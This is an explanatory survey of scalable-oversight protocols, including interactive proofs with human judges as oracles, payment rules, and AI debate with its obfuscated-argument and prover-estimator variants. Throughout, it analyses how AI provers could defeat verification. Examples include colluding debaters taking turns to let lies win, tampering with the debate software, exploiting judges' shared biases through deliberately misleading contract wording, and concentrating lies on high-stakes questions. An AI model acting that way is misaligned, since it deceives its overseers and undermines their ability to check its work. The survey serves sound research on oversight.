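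A well-designed check can limit the risk of accepting a wrong answer more than redoing the calculation with the same effort. To check a claimed product of two large tables of numbers, $AB = C$, a person can pick a random column $r$ of zeros and ones and compare $A(Br)$ with $Cr$. This takes far less arithmetic than multiplying the tables, and it catches a wrong product at least half of the time. In the paper's example, five such checks limit the chance of accepting a wrong product to 3.3% and guarantee that a right one passes at least 91% of the time. Multiplying the tables directly with the same total effort limits the chance of false acceptance only to 6.2%, because a long calculation leaves more room for slips.

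The paper assumes these human error rates without testing them on people. A more generous assumption about direct multiplication would bring that method within the 5% target too. The bounds also have to hold against an AI that presents accurate replies confusingly, which an average error rate from cooperative conversations would not establish.

### What a learned verifier gains and loses

A fixed verifier works only where someone can write a sound test, which isn't possible for most descriptions of software in ordinary English. Hammond and Adam-Day aim their method at such tasks, where translating the description into formal logic is impractical. A learned verifier can handle them if it can train on examples with known answers.

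The need for correct labels also limits where the method can be used. Both the school mathematics and the programming experiments relied on such labels, which came from answer keys and test cases. Kirchner and colleagues hope that training on problems with known answers will carry over to problems without them, but they could not test this because they trained on only one kind of problem.

The wider range comes with the loss of the guarantee against unfamiliar provers, and some theorists are trying to recover part of that guarantee. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) studies verifiers that learn from examples but, for most problems, accept no false chain of reasoning. One such verifier accepts a chain only if every checking rule that fits the examples would accept it. As long as the correct rule is among the candidates, the verifier accepts no false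 argument, however clever the prover is. It may also reject many correct arguments, so it gives up some completeness to keep soundness.

The guarantee assumes that the problems come from the same source as the training examples. This assumption is reasonable when people choose the questions, but an AI system that writes software could favour the rare programs on which the verifier fails.

*Verify to Amplify* (2026) considers a verifier that keeps learning as it interacts with provers that adapt to it. After each decision, a trusted source can correct the verifier. Such results typically limit the total number of mistakes over a sequence of questions, even when an opponent picks the sequence. But they don't control when the mistakes happen, so a hostile prover could cause one on the decision that matters most. They also require a trusted source that can recognise a mistake after the fact.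 For a long contract or a large program, that source might have to be a human expert.

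## What if correctness rests on human judgement and no payoff can be written down?

When a task depends on a lawyer's judgement, the verifier has no formula for that judgement. It can only treat the judgement as an oracle, which it can query without seeing how it reaches its answers. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* treats each human judgement as a single step that any computation can use. The same model covers a database too large to read in full, such as the web.

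### A judge has no polynomial

Sum-check works because the verifier can evaluate a formula's polynomial at numbers that have no logical meaning. In the example with "$x_1$ or ($x_2$ and $x_3$)", the verifier finished by putting 3, 2 and 5 into the polynomial and getting −17.

Now a lawyer replaces the formula. The lawyer rules on eight clauses, labelled 000 to 111, and approves the five whose labels made the formula true. No clause is labelled "3, 2, 5", so the lawyer can't supply the last number.

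The verifier could work it out from the lawyer's verdicts by giving each clause a weight, which is the product of three factors, one for each place in its label. In the first place, a 1 contributes a factor of 3 and a 0 contributes 1 − 3 = −2. The other two places work the same way with 2 and 5. The five approved clauses have weights of −20, 12, −15, −24 and 30, which again add up to −17. The other three have weights of −8, 10 and 16. No weight is zero, so a different verdict on any of the eight clauses would change the total. The verifier would therefore have to ask about every clause, which is the work the interactive proof is meant to avoid.

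### Proofs that work with any oracle

A proof system *relativizes* if it still works when the computation queries an oracle, whatever the oracle's answers are. Chen and colleagues quote UK AISI's alignment team as claiming that "in order to be relevant to AI safety, an interactive proof result must relativize". This requirement is hard to avoid for tasks that depend on human judgement, but the claim is too strong if taken literally, since a verifier can check a greatest common divisor without consulting any judge.

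Shamir's theorem, IP = PSPACE, doesn't cover this case. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024) that the equality is false once computations can consult a black box, and they cite proofs of this from 1994.

Parity illustrates the difficulty. Suppose there are 10,000 clauses, and the question is whether a lawyer would reject an odd number of them. Changing any one verdict flips the answer. Suppose also that the verifier asks the lawyer about at most 100 clauses and always accepts an honest proof.

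When the number is odd, an honest prover can convince the verifier that it is. If the lawyer's verdict on one randomly chosen clause is then changed, the number becomes even, but a dishonest prover can behave exactly as the honest one did before the change. The verifier sees a difference only if it asks about that clause, which happens with probability at most 1%. It therefore accepts the false claim that the number is odd at least 99% of the time. To accept it less than half the time, the verifier would have to ask about more than half of the clauses.

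The dishonest prover in this argument does no more computing than the honest one, so cryptography doesn't help. The argument also shows why the theorem about PSPACE no longer holds when correctness depends on human judgement. A machine with little memory could ask a judge $2^{100}$ questions and track whether the number of rejections was odd, but no verifier could confirm the result with a realistic number of questions.

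Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025) prove in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* that no succinct argument based on a random oracle can verify every computation that queries that oracle. A random oracle in effect tosses a fresh coin to answer each new question, and repeats that answer if the question comes up again. Human judgement has far more pattern than coin tosses, so the result doesn't rule out proofs for particular tasks, but it does mean that a general method needs some extra assumption. Debate adds a second prover that competes with the first, while Chen and colleagues keep a single prover and make assumptions about the computation or the oracle.

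### Computations that tolerate a few wrong answers

The main assumption is *robustness*. A computation is $\varepsilon$-robust if changing at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's answers never changes its output.

Suppose a program reads a contract and generates 10,000 questions for a lawyer, such as whether a clause is clear or conflicts with another one. It accepts the contract if at least 9,000 answers are favourable. The program is 1% robust if changing 100 answers never alters the outcome, which means every contract must get either at least 9,100 favourable answers or at most 8,899. The formal definition requires this of every contract, but the proofs use it only for contracts that the program should reject.

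For a simple tally like this one, the verifier doesn't need a prover, because it could ask the lawyer a random sample of the questions and estimate the total. A prover becomes useful when working out the questions, or combining the answers, takes more computing than the verifier can do.

Chen and colleagues' example is stricter because every passage of the contract has to be right, so one changed answer can turn a rejection into an acceptance, as with parity. A proof that tolerates errors in 1% of answers can only show that at most about 1% of the passages are bad. That isn't enough if a single bad clause exposes a company to unlimited liability.

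Robustness is also harder to achieve when later questions depend on earlier answers. If the first question is which country's law governs the contract, a wrong answer may change every later question, yet a robust program must still reach the right outcome. AISI expects most computations in practice to include at least one unstable point like this. The verifier may not know where that point is, but if it does, it can put the question to the lawyer directly.

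### Spot checks on a fixed list

The simplest of Chen and colleagues' protocols assumes that a cheating prover has limited computing power. For the contract, it works like this:

1. The prover runs the program and lists all 10,000 questions with the lawyer's answers. It sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, so that it cannot change any entry later.
2. The prover gives a short cryptographic argument that the list is consistent: given these answers, the program asks exactly these questions and then accepts the contract.
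3. The verifier picks entries at random, and the prover reveals them. The verifier puts those questions to the lawyer.
4. The verifier accepts if the argument is valid and all of the lawyer's answers match the list.

The second step avoids the problem with sum-check by treating the lawyer's answers as ordinary data. Everything the program does between questions can be described exactly, so the usual tools apply, and only the spot checks involve the lawyer.

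If at most 1% of the answers on the list are false, robustness ensures that the outcome is still right. If more than 1% are false, each spot check has a more than 1% chance of finding a false one. The verifier therefore needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$, or 100, judgements, with the exact number depending on how much risk it will accept. A prover with slightly more than 1% false answers escapes detection about 37% of the time with 100 checks, about 13% with 200, and less than 0.1% with 688. These numbers would be the same for a million questions as for 10,000.

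In the formal model, both parties can query the oracle, and the honest prover asks it every question. An AI system that put all 10,000 questions to the lawyer would save no human time, so it has to predict the lawyer's answers instead.

But the protocol rejects the proof after a single mismatch. An honest AI that predicts 99.9% of the lawyer's answers correctly would still fail a round of 200 checks about 18% of the time. At 98% accuracy, it would fail more than 98% of the time. A perfect AI would fail just as often if the lawyer's own answers changed from one day to the next in 2% of cases. A practical version would have to tolerate some mismatches, and would then need more checks to distinguish an honest but imperfect AI from a cheating one.

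### Provers with unlimited computing power

Fingerprints don't bind a prover that can break the cryptography, so Chen and colleagues also give versions that are sound against every prover. These use an *interactive proof of proximity*, in which the verifier reads only a few entries of a long list. Because it reads so few, it can reliably reject a list only if the list differs substantially from every valid one.

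If the program fixes all its questions in advance, the prover keeps the list and uses a proof of proximity to show that the list leads to acceptance. At the end, the verifier names the entries it needs, the prover sends them, and the verifier asks the lawyer those questions. The prover then uses Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum's protocol to show that the program really asks those questions, because otherwise the prover could substitute ones with more convenient answers.

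After these checks, the verifier has read only entries of the true list. For a contract that should fail, robustness means the true list differs in more than 1% of its entries from every list that would pass, so the proof of proximity fails with high probability.

The questions often depend on earlier answers. If the lawyer says that clause 12 limits the company's liability, the next question may be whether clause 48 undermines that limit. The prover can't use an ordinary proof to show that this second question is the right one, because that depends on the lawyer's judgement. Chen and colleagues sort the questions into levels, where each question depends only on answers from earlier levels. The prover gives a proof of proximity for the last level, then another to show that those questions follow from the earlier answers, and so on back to the first level. The questions in the first level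 depend only on the contract, so an ordinary proof is enough.

This leaves a loophole, because a proof of proximity shows only that the later questions follow from *some* list close to the true one. There may be many such lists, and a few changed answers early on may lead to very different questions later. The prover could wait to see which entries the verifier requests, then choose whichever list suits it.

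To prevent this, the prover must send a checksum of every level's list at the start. No two different lists that are both close to the true one have the same checksum, so the prover can't switch from one nearby list to another.

A small checksum of this kind consists of the number of "yes" answers and the sum of their positions. If positions 4 to 8 in a list of eight are "yes", the checksum is 5 and 30. Any two different lists that each differ from this one in at most one place have different checksums, because either their numbers of "yes" answers differ or a "yes" has moved to another position, which changes the sum. The checksums in the actual protocol are based on error-correcting codes and handle many more changes. They bind even a prover with unlimited computing power, but they are much longer than a cryptographic fingerprint.

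### What the protocols cost

In the table below, $\ell$ is the number of questions the program asks, $d$ is the number of levels, $D$ is the length of the longest chain of steps in the computation, and $n$ is the length of the input. Where $\sigma$ appears, the chance of accepting a false claim is $2^{-\sigma}$. The table leaves out constants, logarithmic factors in the first two rows, and factors for the length of a question and the strength of the cryptography.

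| Setting | Sound against | Oracle answers the verifier needs | Rounds | Verifier's running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, all questions fixed in advance | Every prover | $\sigma/\varepsilon$ | $D$ | $\sigma(\varepsilon\ell D + 1/\varepsilon + n)$ |
| Robust, questions in $d$ levels | Every prover | $\sigma d/\varepsilon$ | $dD$ | $\sigma d(\varepsilon\ell D + 1/\varepsilon + n)$ |
| Robust, questions of either kind | Provers with limited computing power | $1/\varepsilon$, for an error of at most 1/2 | A fixed number | $1/\varepsilon + n$ |
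| Any computation, but the oracle is a low-degree polynomial | Provers with limited computing power | 1 | $\log n$ | $n$ |

Requiring soundness against every prover can eliminate the saving in human judgements. With 1% robustness, five levels and an error of about one in a million ($\sigma = 20$), the formula in the second row gives $20 \times 5 \times 100 = 10{,}000$ judgements, before constants. The program needs that many in total, so the protocol would save human time only for programs that need many more.

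All of these protocols also require an exact description of the program that generates the questions and combines the answers. Human judgement can supply individual answers, but someone must still specify how to combine them to decide whether a contract is good. Chen and colleagues list two open problems, which are how to handle tasks without such a description and how to find out which realistic tasks are robust. They have not yet tested the protocols in experiments.

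### Databases with a polynomial

The protocol in the last row of the table assumes that the oracle is a polynomial of low degree instead of assuming robustness. The prover commits to a polynomial $G$ that encodes the questions ($G(1)$ is the first question, $G(2)$ the second, and so on) and a polynomial $F$ that encodes the answers. The prover shows that the computation accepts with these questions and answers. The verifier then picks a random number $u$, has the prover reveal $G(u)$ and $F(u)$, and asks the oracle whether $F(u)$ is the right answer to $G(u)$.

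If any answer is false, $F$ differs from the polynomial that encodes the true answers, and a single random test almost always reveals the difference, as in sum-check. This lets the protocol verify even a parity with one query.

The weighting method that gave −17 for the eight clauses can turn any database into such a polynomial. But the verifier then needs a trusted party to evaluate the polynomial at a random point, which generally involves every entry in the database. An organisation with a trusted copy of the data could offer this as a service, but a lawyer couldn't, because $G(u)$ will almost never be a question about a real clause. Chen and colleagues see the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn. A proof based on such a model would establish what the model would output, which might differ from the lawyer's judgement.

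### Errors that judges share

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural assumption when the oracle is a person, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on a handful of their answers wouldn't mean much. They suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, by rephrasing questions or taking the majority answer from several people.

This works well if people make independent mistakes. Suppose each lawyer gets 10% of the questions wrong. A majority of five independent lawyers would be wrong on about 86 of the 10,000 questions. The contract program tolerates 100 errors, so it would usually reach the right outcome. But if all the lawyers misread the same 10% of the questions, the majority would be wrong on about 1,000 questions, however many lawyers take part.

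AISI says that the biases of human judges are highly correlated, both between judges and over time. It gives no figures, so it is unclear how far real panels fall short of independence. But the contract program tolerates so few errors that a blind spot affecting 2% of the questions would break it.

Spot checks can't detect errors that the judges share, because they compare the prover's answers with those same judges' answers. They can even penalise an honest prover. Suppose 300 clauses contain a defect that lawyers routinely overlook. An AI system that correctly marked all 300 as defective would disagree with the lawyers on 3% of the answers and pass 200 checks only about 0.2% of the time, so it has to repeat the lawyers' mistake to get its proof accepted.

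An AI that drafts the contract can also create such errors on purpose, by choosing wording that lawyers tend to misread. Robustness does not protect against this if the AI can do it in more than 1% of the questions. Whether debate protocols can block questions that exploit systematic human bias is on AISI's list of open problems. For similar reasons, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists "good human input" as a condition separate from what the protocol provides.

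### Paying for a prediction of the judge

Azar and Micali's one-round protocol uses the formula only to check whether one random setting satisfies it. A lawyer can likewise judge whether one clause is acceptable. The prover predicts how many of the 10,000 clauses the lawyer would approve, and the verifier asks the lawyer about one random clause and pays the prover by Brier's rule.

The rule uses only the yes-or-no result of that test, so the prover does best by reporting the true share whether the result comes from a formula or a person. The payment protocol therefore seems to relativize, and it needs only one human judgement. This is an inference from how the protocol works, not a theorem from a paper about human judges.

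If the prover maximises its payment, the verifier therefore doesn't need a formula for what makes a clause acceptable, because it can compute the payment without one. It can even learn whether the number of rejected clauses is odd, because a prover that maximises its average payment will report the exact number. This doesn't contradict the argument about parity, which concerns provers that could have any goal.

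But the incentive is extremely weak. With a maximum payment of \$2, a report that is off by one clause costs the prover two millionths of a cent on average. Overstating the lawyer's approvals by 100 clauses costs it a fiftieth of a cent. An AI that wants people to sign the contract has an outside stake, and even a very small stake could outweigh these losses.

Campanelli and Gennaro's counting protocol, which ends with a spot check of one pair, would give the prover a stronger incentive to be honest but would require two judgements instead of one. If every pair is equally likely to be checked, a prover that reports a false total loses at least 1/5,000 of its payment on average. As a share of the payment, that is about 20,000 times the smallest loss under Brier's rule. The protocol evaluates only real clauses, so it too should work with a human judge.

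Either way, the payment rewards predicting the lawyer's judgement, including the lawyer's errors. If 9,600 clauses are sound but the lawyer would approve 9,900, the prover earns the most by reporting 9,900, even if it knows about the 300 defects the lawyer would miss.

The incentive is worse if the same AI writes the contract. Under Brier's rule, an accurate prover earns 1.82 on average if the lawyer would approve 90% of the clauses, and 2 if the lawyer would approve all of them. The AI can therefore earn more by making the lawyer's approval more certain, either by writing better clauses or by writing clauses whose faults the lawyer won't notice.

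Because the verifier needs so few judgements, it can use a better judge. At ten minutes per clause, a lawyer would take almost 1,700 hours to read the whole contract. If the verifier needs a verdict on only one or two clauses, it can have a panel of specialists study each one for a week. The AI would then have to predict what the panel would conclude after careful study, instead of what one lawyer would think after a quick reading. But the payment would still reward the AI for repeating any mistake that the whole panel would make.

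## Can a second AI system replace a known payoff?

A second AI system can make up for the lack of a known payoff formula, but the verifier still has to know something about both systems' goals. Suppose only a lawyer can tell whether a contract clause is acceptable. If two AI systems disagree about the contract and each aims to prove the other wrong, they can narrow their dispute to one clause and let the lawyer decide it. If both aim to get the contract signed instead, neither has a reason to object to an unacceptable clause.

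Complexity theorists call such a contest a *refereed game*. *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* describes the usual model, in which two provers argue before a weak verifier. One prover is always honest and the other always tries to mislead the verifier.

### From 10,000 clauses to one

Parity was the hard case for a single prover. To learn whether a lawyer would reject an odd number of 10,000 clauses, the verifier had to ask the lawyer about more than half of them. With two opposed provers, the verifier has to ask about only one clause.

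Suppose the true number of rejections is even, but Alice, the first prover, claims it is odd. The verifier asks her about each half of the list. To be consistent, she must say "odd" for one half and "even" for the other, and one of those statements is false. Bob, the second prover, points to the false one, and Alice has to split that half the same way. After at most 14 splits, a single clause is left, and the lawyer rules on it. If Alice's original claim is true, she can answer truthfully throughout, and the lawyer will confirm her answer on whichever clause Bob's disputes lead to.

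A lone dishonest prover could hide one changed verdict among thousands. But Bob can predict the lawyer's verdicts as well as Alice can, so he shows the verifier which one was changed.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems with a game of this kind. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. Each agent tries to maximise its chance of winning. After training, the developer can ask an agent for its answer without running the debate.

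Irving and colleagues proved that debate can settle every problem in PSPACE if the agents play perfectly and the judge is a suitable fast algorithm. The proof is short because every such problem can be restated as asking who wins a certain game, which the debaters can then play. For example, suppose two players take turns setting the variables of "$x_1$ or ($x_2$ and $x_3$)", and Alice claims that the first player can make the formula true. She sets $x_1$ to true, Bob sets $x_2$, she sets $x_3$, and the judge evaluates the formula once.

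The verifier's last step can also be a question to a lawyer about a real clause. Chen and colleagues note that debate's PSPACE result therefore relativizes, unlike Shamir's.

### Each side has to want to win

The guarantee for debate holds against any strategy a dishonest prover might use, provided the other prover plays honestly and well. If both are dishonest, it does not apply. At least one prover therefore needs a reason to expose the other's lies, and the reward for winning is supposed to supply it.

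Suppose the winner of each debate gets 1 and the loser gets 0, but both debaters also gain $s$ whenever the judge accepts a false claim. In a single debate, Bob exposes Alice's lie if $s$ is less than 1. Over many debates, they can do better by taking turns letting each other win with a lie. Each then averages $\tfrac12 + s$ per debate, compared with $\tfrac12$ for evenly matched honest debaters, so both benefit whenever $s$ is positive. Either could still break the arrangement to win an extra debate, so it depends on trust, the prospect of future debates, or the shared reasoning that worried critics of Christiano's genies.

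Without a stake outside the debate, the debaters have nothing to trade, because whatever one gains the other loses. Irving and colleagues argue from this that agents that remember past debates should still play each one as if it were the only one. They also considered rewarding both agents when both seem honest, and noted that the agents could then collude on consistent but false statements. A sufficiently strong agent might even tamper with the software so that both sides win forever.

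*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) says that the 2018 paper mentions that the game is zero-sum but doesn't formalise or analyse it. It adds that *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) did attempt a formal game, but one where the designer can choose the agents' utility function. The first criticism is a little harsh, since the PSPACE theorem does describe optimal play. But the theorem assumes that the debaters want to win, and a developer who trains a network can choose only its reward.

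### Equal ability, and lies that are hard to defend

Debate also requires that the two sides be about equally strong. If Alice is much more capable than Bob, she may be able to tell lies that he cannot refute. Irving and colleagues suggest using the same network for both sides, and perhaps letting each side see the other's internal activations. Using the same network makes the debaters equally strong, but it may also give them the same learned objective. If that objective includes an interest in the judge's conclusion, both copies share that interest and can benefit from taking turns.

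Even equally matched debaters may not expose lies unless "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues (2018) present as an empirical claim that could hold in some settings and not in others. Human judges tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, so a popular falsehood may survive a good rebuttal. Training could also cycle between honesty and lying, because once both agents are honest, they may forget how to spot lies, and an agent that starts lying again will win for a while. Lazy verifiers have a similar problem when no prover cheats.

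Irving and colleagues tested a small version of the game with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that had learned to recognise a digit from a few nonzero pixels. Two debaters, one who had to be honest and one who had to lie, saw the whole image. They committed to different digits, then took turns revealing one pixel at a time.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest debater wins, liar commits to a digit first | Honest debater wins, liar need not commit |
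|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

As in sum-check, a lying debater does much worse if it has to commit early. The successful lies were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Debaters could reveal only nonzero pixels, so an honest debater could not show the empty space that distinguishes a 5 from an 8.

The experiment shows that honesty was usually the better strategy in this game, but not that training would produce honest debaters. The debaters were search programs that could query the judge without limit, and they couldn't misreport the pixels.

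### Writing everything down

The 2018 theorem may require the honest debater to do exponential computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* removes this requirement for problems that can be solved, or whose solutions can be checked, in a reasonable time. The honest debater does little more work than solving the problem would take, and still wins against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

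The debater has to write out its whole argument in steps that a person could judge. For the contract, Alice writes down all 10,000 answers she expects from the lawyer, and Bob names one he thinks is wrong. The lawyer judges only that answer. Chen and colleagues' single-prover protocol needed a hundred or more judgements and a computation that tolerates wrong answers in 1% of cases. Here one judgement is enough even if a single bad clause would spoil the contract, because Bob will find that clause if he can and wants to.

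When developers use the trained system, no human takes part. They trust the first model's answer unless the second model points out a flaw. The second model's silence therefore counts in the prover's favour, whereas a classical verifier rejects a claim if the prover stays silent. If the second model has learned to let certain lies pass, nothing else in the protocol will catch them.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how little a judge has to read. Suppose the question is what a logic circuit outputs. One debater, Alice, writes down the value of every gate, and the other, Bob, gives the number of a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. For a circuit of about a million gates, the judge reads 20 bits to find out which gate Bob means, then three more for the gate's value and its two inputs. For any question that debate can settle,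 the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. This doesn't measure how long a person needs to understand those bits. The model also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Writing out the whole argument can take far too much work, so it would be better if Alice could summarise and Bob could ask for details only where he has doubts. The *obfuscated arguments problem*, which Beth Barnes described in 2020, arises in such debates.

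Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can quickly test the number and learn that it is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob knows that one of the ten claims is false, but not which one. He picks a range, and Alice divides it into ten again. There are about $10^{300}$ numbers below the square root, so Bob's chance of reaching the factor after 300 rounds is only $10^{-300}$.

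Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so both sides have equal ability, but the lie is still easier to tell than to refute. The problem also arose unplanned in Barnes's experiments with human debaters.

### Asking for probabilities instead of a flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, no longer ask Bob to find the flaw. He only has to say how likely each claim is. The protocol goes roughly like this:

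1. Alice breaks her claim into a few smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for the possible combinations of true and false among them.
3. Alice picks one of the smaller claims and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. They repeat the process on that claim.
4. In each round, Alice earns a reward if Bob's new estimates disagree with his earlier one in the direction she predicted, and loses if they disagree in the other direction. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's new estimates.
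5. Bob's payoff is the negative of Alice's, and the stakes rise from round to round.

In the example with ten ranges, Bob says that exactly one range contains a factor and that he has no idea which. This agrees with his view that the number isn't prime, and it gives each of Alice's ten claims a probability of 0.9. If she picks a claim at random and says that 0.9 is too low, she gains 0.1 when the claim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. On average she earns

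$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.$$

Obfuscation no longer pays, because she would have to know where the flaw is in order to profit from Bob's uncertainty.

The difficulty is now with honest arguments. If the number really were prime, Bob could give the same estimates, and Alice would earn only 0.1 for showing that one of them was too low. After 300 rounds of smaller and smaller errors, she would earn about $10^{-300}$ of the largest payment, so she has to find a better argument.

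Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a better argument *stable*. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$. The argument about ten ranges has $\rho = 10$, because a one-in-ten chance of error in each claim can make the conclusion certain to be wrong. If a conclusion needs only two of three pieces of evidence, and all three are sound, it changes only if at least two of them fail, so $\rho$ is 1.5.

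The main theorem has two parts, for a debate with $d$ levels:

- An honest Alice who can answer every smaller claim and has a $\rho$-stable argument earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average, whatever Bob does.
- For any strategy that Alice might use, there is a strategy for Bob that limits her average payoff to $\Pr[\text{Alice is right}]/\rho^{d+1} + \eta$, where $\eta$ is an allowance that Bob can shrink by doing more computing.

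An Alice who is always wrong therefore earns at most $\eta$, even if her arguments are unstable or obfuscated. If an honest Alice has only unstable arguments, she may lose too, so the protocol errs towards rejecting true claims. When the stability and knowledge conditions hold on nearly all questions, Alice answers correctly with probability at least $1-5\epsilon$ in every approximate equilibrium where she commits to her strategy first. (Here $\epsilon$ sets how rarely the conditions may fail.)

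Stability also makes training faster. If each claim splits into three and there are five levels, a Bob who picks claims at random will reach a single flaw on average once in 243 debates. With $\rho = 1.5$, he should in theory get a useful training signal after about eight debates, ignoring constant factors.

An earlier version of the theorem was wrong because it defined stability using probabilities that depended on the other claims. Three of the paper's authors found and corrected the error. The definition above is from the July 2026 revision.

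The corrected theorem doesn't show that developers can train a good Bob. It bounds the size of his strategy, but with three claims per level, five levels and $\rho = 1.5$, the bound is already several million times the length of the question, ignoring constant factors. Each step may also involve running Alice's model. The proof constructs the strategy with an algorithm that nobody can run, because it needs the true answers. The limit on Alice's payoff is also an average over questions, so it doesn't prevent her from lying only on the few that matter most.

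### Barnes's objections

Barnes replied in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a post that introduced the protocol. She was impressed by the formal work but did not think that it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also found the paper's title a bit misleading. (The 2026 revision keeps the title, though its abstract claims only to "mitigate" the problem.)

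Jacob Pfau asked Barnes whether she had already known that obfuscation threatened only completeness, or whether she thought the theorem's Bob was too inefficient to matter in practice. She answered that she had always seen it as a completeness problem. A judge can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part is telling a large, honest argument from a dishonest one that looks the same, and in her view the protocol doesn't do this for the examples in her original post.

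She saw two reasons for hope. Obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct or because debaters usually have a compact, stable argument for what they know. Or someone might design a protocol that detects when the debaters would know where any flaw was. A mathematician, for instance, may see at once which lemma in a long proof looks wrong. When debaters can do this, an honest proof should be trustworthy even if it is long and every step matters.

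Barnes read the 2025 definition as excluding any argument where errors add up, such as a proof in which every step has to be right, and Irving agreed. The corrected definition allows such arguments, but if a proof has $q$ steps at each level, $\rho$ equals $q$ and the protocol does no better than choosing steps at random.

Another commenter, Gurkenglas, asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the protocol needs some assurance that Bob knows what Alice knows, and that it fails if Alice is a much stronger model. Charlie Steiner suggested in another comment that if judges had a systematic bias, Alice could choose claims that force Bob either to disagree with the judges or to contradict himself. Irving considered this a big issue, because biased judgements can make the answer wrong even if the protocol works perfectly.

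The experiments have not resolved the disagreement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report some positive signs that debates between language models, with another language model as the judge, lead to more accurate judgements on standard datasets. But Irving said in 2025 that most follow-up experiments had been too weak to detect obfuscation. Barnes wanted fewer, deeper experiments with well-trained human judges, to test whether debate gets the right answer very reliably rather than whether it beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin.

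### Provers on a payroll

A verifier can also pay several provers to work as a team. In *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers*, the provers share one payment, so they don't need to be opponents. The verifier must still stop them from communicating during the questioning, and their shares of the payment must not depend on what happens during it.

With two or more provers, the payment rule for a single NP question, which pays 1/2 for "no" and either 1 or 0 for "yes", also works for NEXP. NEXP certificates are too long for the verifier to read, so it tests a "yes" by questioning the provers separately, as in a classical multi-prover proof. A false "yes" passes with probability at most 1/3, so the team loses at least a sixth of the maximum payment on average by lying. The verifier can therefore believe either answer, whereas the classical proof could confirm only "yes".

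In *Non-Cooperative Rational Interactive Proofs*, Chen, McCauley and Singh study provers that each want only their own payment. Arthur hires Merlin to solve a problem and Megan to check his answer. He sets their pay so that Megan gains by agreeing when Merlin is right and by contradicting him when he is wrong. Neither prover has to be honest by nature, whereas the usual refereed game requires one who is.

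The payment must also rule out empty threats, so Chen, McCauley and Singh require each prover's honest answer to be its best choice at every stage, even at stages the provers should never reach if everyone plays well.

Rewarding each prover separately helps when later questions depend on earlier answers. Provers that share a reward may answer an early question wrongly to get easier questions later, as Merlin could when he answered a series of questions alone. If different provers answer the questions and each keeps only its own reward, a prover that lies early doesn't benefit from the easier questions.

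The table compares what ideal provers with unlimited computing power could settle under each relation. The results for the two kinds of paid provers assume that lying reduces the prover's reward by a noticeable amount.

| Relation between the provers | Contact during the exchange | Problems within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents, as in debate | Every message is public | PSPACE |
| Opponents with private messages to the verifier | None | EXP: everything solvable in exponential time |
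| A team with one shared payment | None | Everything solvable quickly with answers to a list of NEXP questions fixed in advance |
| Individuals, each with its own payment | None | The same, but each NEXP question may depend on earlier answers |

A payment scheme that works for individuals can fail for a team. Suppose Merlin gets 1 if Megan agrees with him and 0 if she proves him wrong, while Megan gets 1/2 for agreeing and 1 for proving him wrong. When Merlin lies, Megan earns more by proving him wrong, and their combined payment is 1. If she agrees instead, they earn 1.5 together, so Merlin can give her 0.6 of his payment and both earn more. Two copies of one AI system may not need a bribe to collude if they care about the same things. The verifier therefore has to know whether the two systems are rivals, individuals or a team before it can choose the right payments.

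### Choosing between two models with one experiment

In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026) use competing provers to judge which of two AI models is more accurate. In their example, both models predict how proteins interact, and checking a single prediction takes an expensive laboratory experiment.

In the simplest version, the verifier picks some proteins at random and asks two provers for the true interactions and for each model's predictions. If the provers agree on everything, it uses their answers. If they disagree, it checks one disputed value with a single experiment to find out which prover is dishonest, and uses the other prover's answers from then on.

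When two models are almost equally good, their predictions may differ on only one protein in a million, and a random sample will probably miss every difference. Canetti and colleagues designed a method in which the provers search for the cases where the models disagree, and the verifier draws random examples from only those cases. For simple right-or-wrong predictions on uniformly chosen inputs, the verifier then picks a model whose error rate is at most $1+\varepsilon$ times the better model's, for any chosen $\varepsilon > 0$. It still needs at most one experiment, whereas with a single prover it would have to check almost every possible input. The provers may have to do an exponential amount of work, though, and Canetti and colleagues show that no general method can avoid this.

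The guarantee requires one prover to follow the protocol. Canetti and colleagues say that such protocols often seem to work with two strategic provers that have opposing goals, but don't prove it. If the provers lied about different proteins, the experiment would expose one liar and lead the verifier to trust the other. If they told the same lie, the verifier would not run an experiment.

### Reports scored against each other

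Sometimes the verifier can't check even one answer. *Peer prediction* is a family of payment rules for this case. The payment for each report depends on how it compares with other people's reports. Uses include peer grading and data collection.

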